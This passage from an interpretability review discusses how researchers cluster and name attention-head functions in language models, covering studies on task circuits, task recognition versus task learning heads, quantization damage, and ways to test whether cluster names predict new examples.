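When a dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, the method found three clusters of sequence completion examples and four of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The circuits for the clusters worked on their own task and had almost no effect on the other. Circuits from random groups of the same examples worked on both tasks, so splitting the data doesn't by itself separate the circuits by task.

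These tasks look so different that clustering the words of the prompts might separate them too. Variants of one task are a harder test, and the results are less clear. For the seven pairs whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction, at least 87% of the examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected from random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits from different clusters clearly covered different variants, while random groups showed a boundary between variants in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

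Rai and colleagues also made the tests on variants somewhat easier for the method by setting the number of clusters to the number of variants. They treat the clusters only as hypotheses about which examples the model handles alike, which seems right given these results. Grouping by contribution still has an advantage over grouping by attention score, because a contribution estimates the effect on the answer, while a score can differ between two examples without affecting the answer.

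### Heads that recognize a task and heads that learn it

Some researchers start from named functions instead of clusters. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied prompts with eight worked examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. Earlier work had divided this problem into task recognition (finding out which labels are possible) and task learning (working out which label goes with which text).

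Yang and colleagues score each head by its output. A language model scores each candidate word as the dot product of its final hidden state with a vector for that word. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" define a plane, and a head's recognition score is the length of its output's projection onto this plane. Its learning score is the amount by which the output favours the correct label over the other, divided by the recognition score.

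Suppose the two word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the correct label is "positive". A head that adds 3 to both labels has a recognition score of √18, or about 4.2, and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and nothing to "negative" scores 1 on both measures.

The evidence that a model divides the task this way comes from removing heads, not from the two lists, because any such ranking puts some heads at the top. In Llama3-8B, Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads from each list and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%, so the model usually still gave a possible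 label, but more often the wrong one.

They also scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn from them, and removing the learning heads then made little difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had much less effect than before. They interpret these results as further evidence that the two functions are independent. But the second result also suggests that "task recognition" is too broad a name. If these heads recognized whatever labels the examples used, removing them should still have had a large effect. The heads may instead promote words related to the original labels.

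Many of the task recognition heads are also induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. A head can be both because "induction" describes where it attends and "task recognition" describes what it writes.

Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the worked examples, while learning heads attended more to the new text. A latent code that pairs the final token with an example's label should therefore tend to have larger entries for recognition heads than for learning heads. However, the recognition heads are mostly in deeper layers than the learning heads, so no single layer's codes would show the whole division.

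### Grouping tasks by the heads they use

In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) mainly studied where damage occurs when a model's weights are stored with only 4 bits each, and how best to use a small amount of extra precision. They also grouped whole tasks, using nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 22 tasks, they recorded how far every head's activity departed from its average over all tasks, then clustered the tasks by the cosine similarity of these profiles.

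They report five groups that recur in all nine models, which they call formal tasks, short-context completion, reading comprehension, factual retrieval and multiple-choice selection. They used the silhouette score to choose the number of groups without labels. The score was clearly highest for two groups, with formal tasks in one and everything else in the other, and had a lower plateau around five. They chose five because it was the finest division that stayed stable across the models, which is a sensible reason but makes the five groups partly their own choice.

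Some tasks were grouped more consistently than others. The easy and hard versions of a science quiz were always in the same group. Identifying the language of a text was grouped with the formal tasks in seven of the nine models, and a test of common sense was grouped with seven different sets of tasks.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested whether the profiles could explain the accuracy lost under 4-bit storage. If a task depends on its pattern of head use, tasks whose pattern changes more should lose more accuracy. Across 198 combinations of task and model, the correlation between change in pattern and loss of accuracy was 0.38, but it fell to 0.05 when they controlled for both the model and the type of task. The original correlation arose because some types of task, and some models, had both larger changes in pattern and larger losses of accuracy.

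The groups could still be meaningful, since the damage may arise outside the heads. But this result is a reason for caution in studies of latent codes, because if codes differ reliably between types of task, a correlation between codes and performance could come entirely from the type of task.

### Names given after the clusters are known

In SRAVEN, we know which rule generated each puzzle, regardless of how the network solves it. For a pretrained model, a subtask label is a hypothesis about how to divide up the model's work, and each of these studies introduces that hypothesis at a different point.

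| Study | What it groups or ranks | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Katzy and colleagues | Patterns of one head on many inputs | Researchers compare the clusters with known patterns |
| Rai and colleagues | Prompts, by the connections that contribute | Known tasks and variants, compared after clustering |
| Yang and colleagues | Heads, by what they write | Two functions defined beforehand |
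| Hu and Ramachandran | Tasks, by the activity of the heads | Researchers describe the groups afterwards |

A mismatch between clusters and labels is therefore hard to interpret. If one label covers several clusters, the model may have several mechanisms for what people consider one subtask, as the entity-binding results suggest. A cluster with no obvious name may be an artifact of the method, or it may correspond to an operation that people have no word for. The square patterns in StarCoder2 could be either. Discarding unnamed clusters would bias a study towards the subtasks that researchers already had in mind.

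Naming clusters after looking at them has the opposite risk, because people can find a common theme in almost any group. Hu and Ramachandran explain that language identification clusters with formal tasks because the models process it as pattern matching. That may be true, but if it had clustered with reading comprehension, one could have explained just as easily that a model has to read a text to identify its language. Since either result would have been easy to explain, the one that occurred gives little support to their explanation.

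Published names for model components can be imprecise even when experts have studied the component closely. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave its highest score to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The name may have suited the prompts in the original study without describing the head well in general.

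### Testing a name

The simplest protection is to fix the possible names in advance. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) first fixed two attention profiles as templates, one for repetition and one for novelty. It then clustered the profiles of 20 selected heads in each of 17 models and compared the three largest clusters with the templates. It also compared the heads in the clusters with the heads that matched a template individually. The average overlap was about 0.74 for both templates, and the two sets were identical in four of the 17 models. A correlation of 0.5 counted as a match, which is quite lenient, but the researchers could not adjust the templates to suit the clusters.

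If clusters have no names in advance, the names they are given should at least let someone predict which cluster a new example belongs to. To test this, one person could name the clusters from half of the examples, and a second person, who has seen only the names, could assign the remaining examples to clusters. With five equally large clusters, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The previous-token head failed a test of this kind, because the prediction implied by its name was wrong more than half the time.

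The people who name the clusters should also be given random groups of examples, without being told which groups are random. This would show how often people find a convincing theme where there is none. If the names of random groups predicted new cases as well as the names of real clusters did, the names would not be evidence that the clusters correspond to subtasks.

Having a language model do the naming doesn't remove the problem. Haklay and colleagues built a system on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on a model's components, describes what they do and groups them. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with those of human researchers on six published circuits. But when asked directly about one of the circuits, Claude could list the heads and their functions without any experiment, so the agreement might have come from memory.

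To test whether the system used the experimental results, the researchers gradually replaced them with randomly permuted ones. Performance dropped substantially once the permuted results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the system must have used the evidence to some extent. Below that level, performance changed little, either because the real pattern was still recognizable or because the system filled the gaps from memory.

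Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that does not require naming the heads' functions. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the query and key weights, and separately the value and output weights. They averaged the two effects to get a distance and computed silhouette scores from these distances. The published groups of heads scored between 0.02 and 0.21 in five cases, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups are better than chance, but by this measure they are not sharply separated.

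This test has a blind spot that the algebra of latent codes makes easy to see. Suppose that two heads are in the same layer, with scores a₁ and a₂ for a key token x and head matrices M₁ and M₂. Either exchange changes what the layer writes for that token by

(a₁ − a₂)(M₂ − M₁)x

This is zero if either the head matrices or the scores are equal. Two heads that always attend to the same tokens with the same strength would therefore count as interchangeable even if they write completely different things. For latent codes, the code swap proposed earlier for SRAVEN would be a better test. If researchers have named a cluster "copy an earlier name", they should be able to insert its codes into a suitable prompt from another cluster and predict which name the model will produce.
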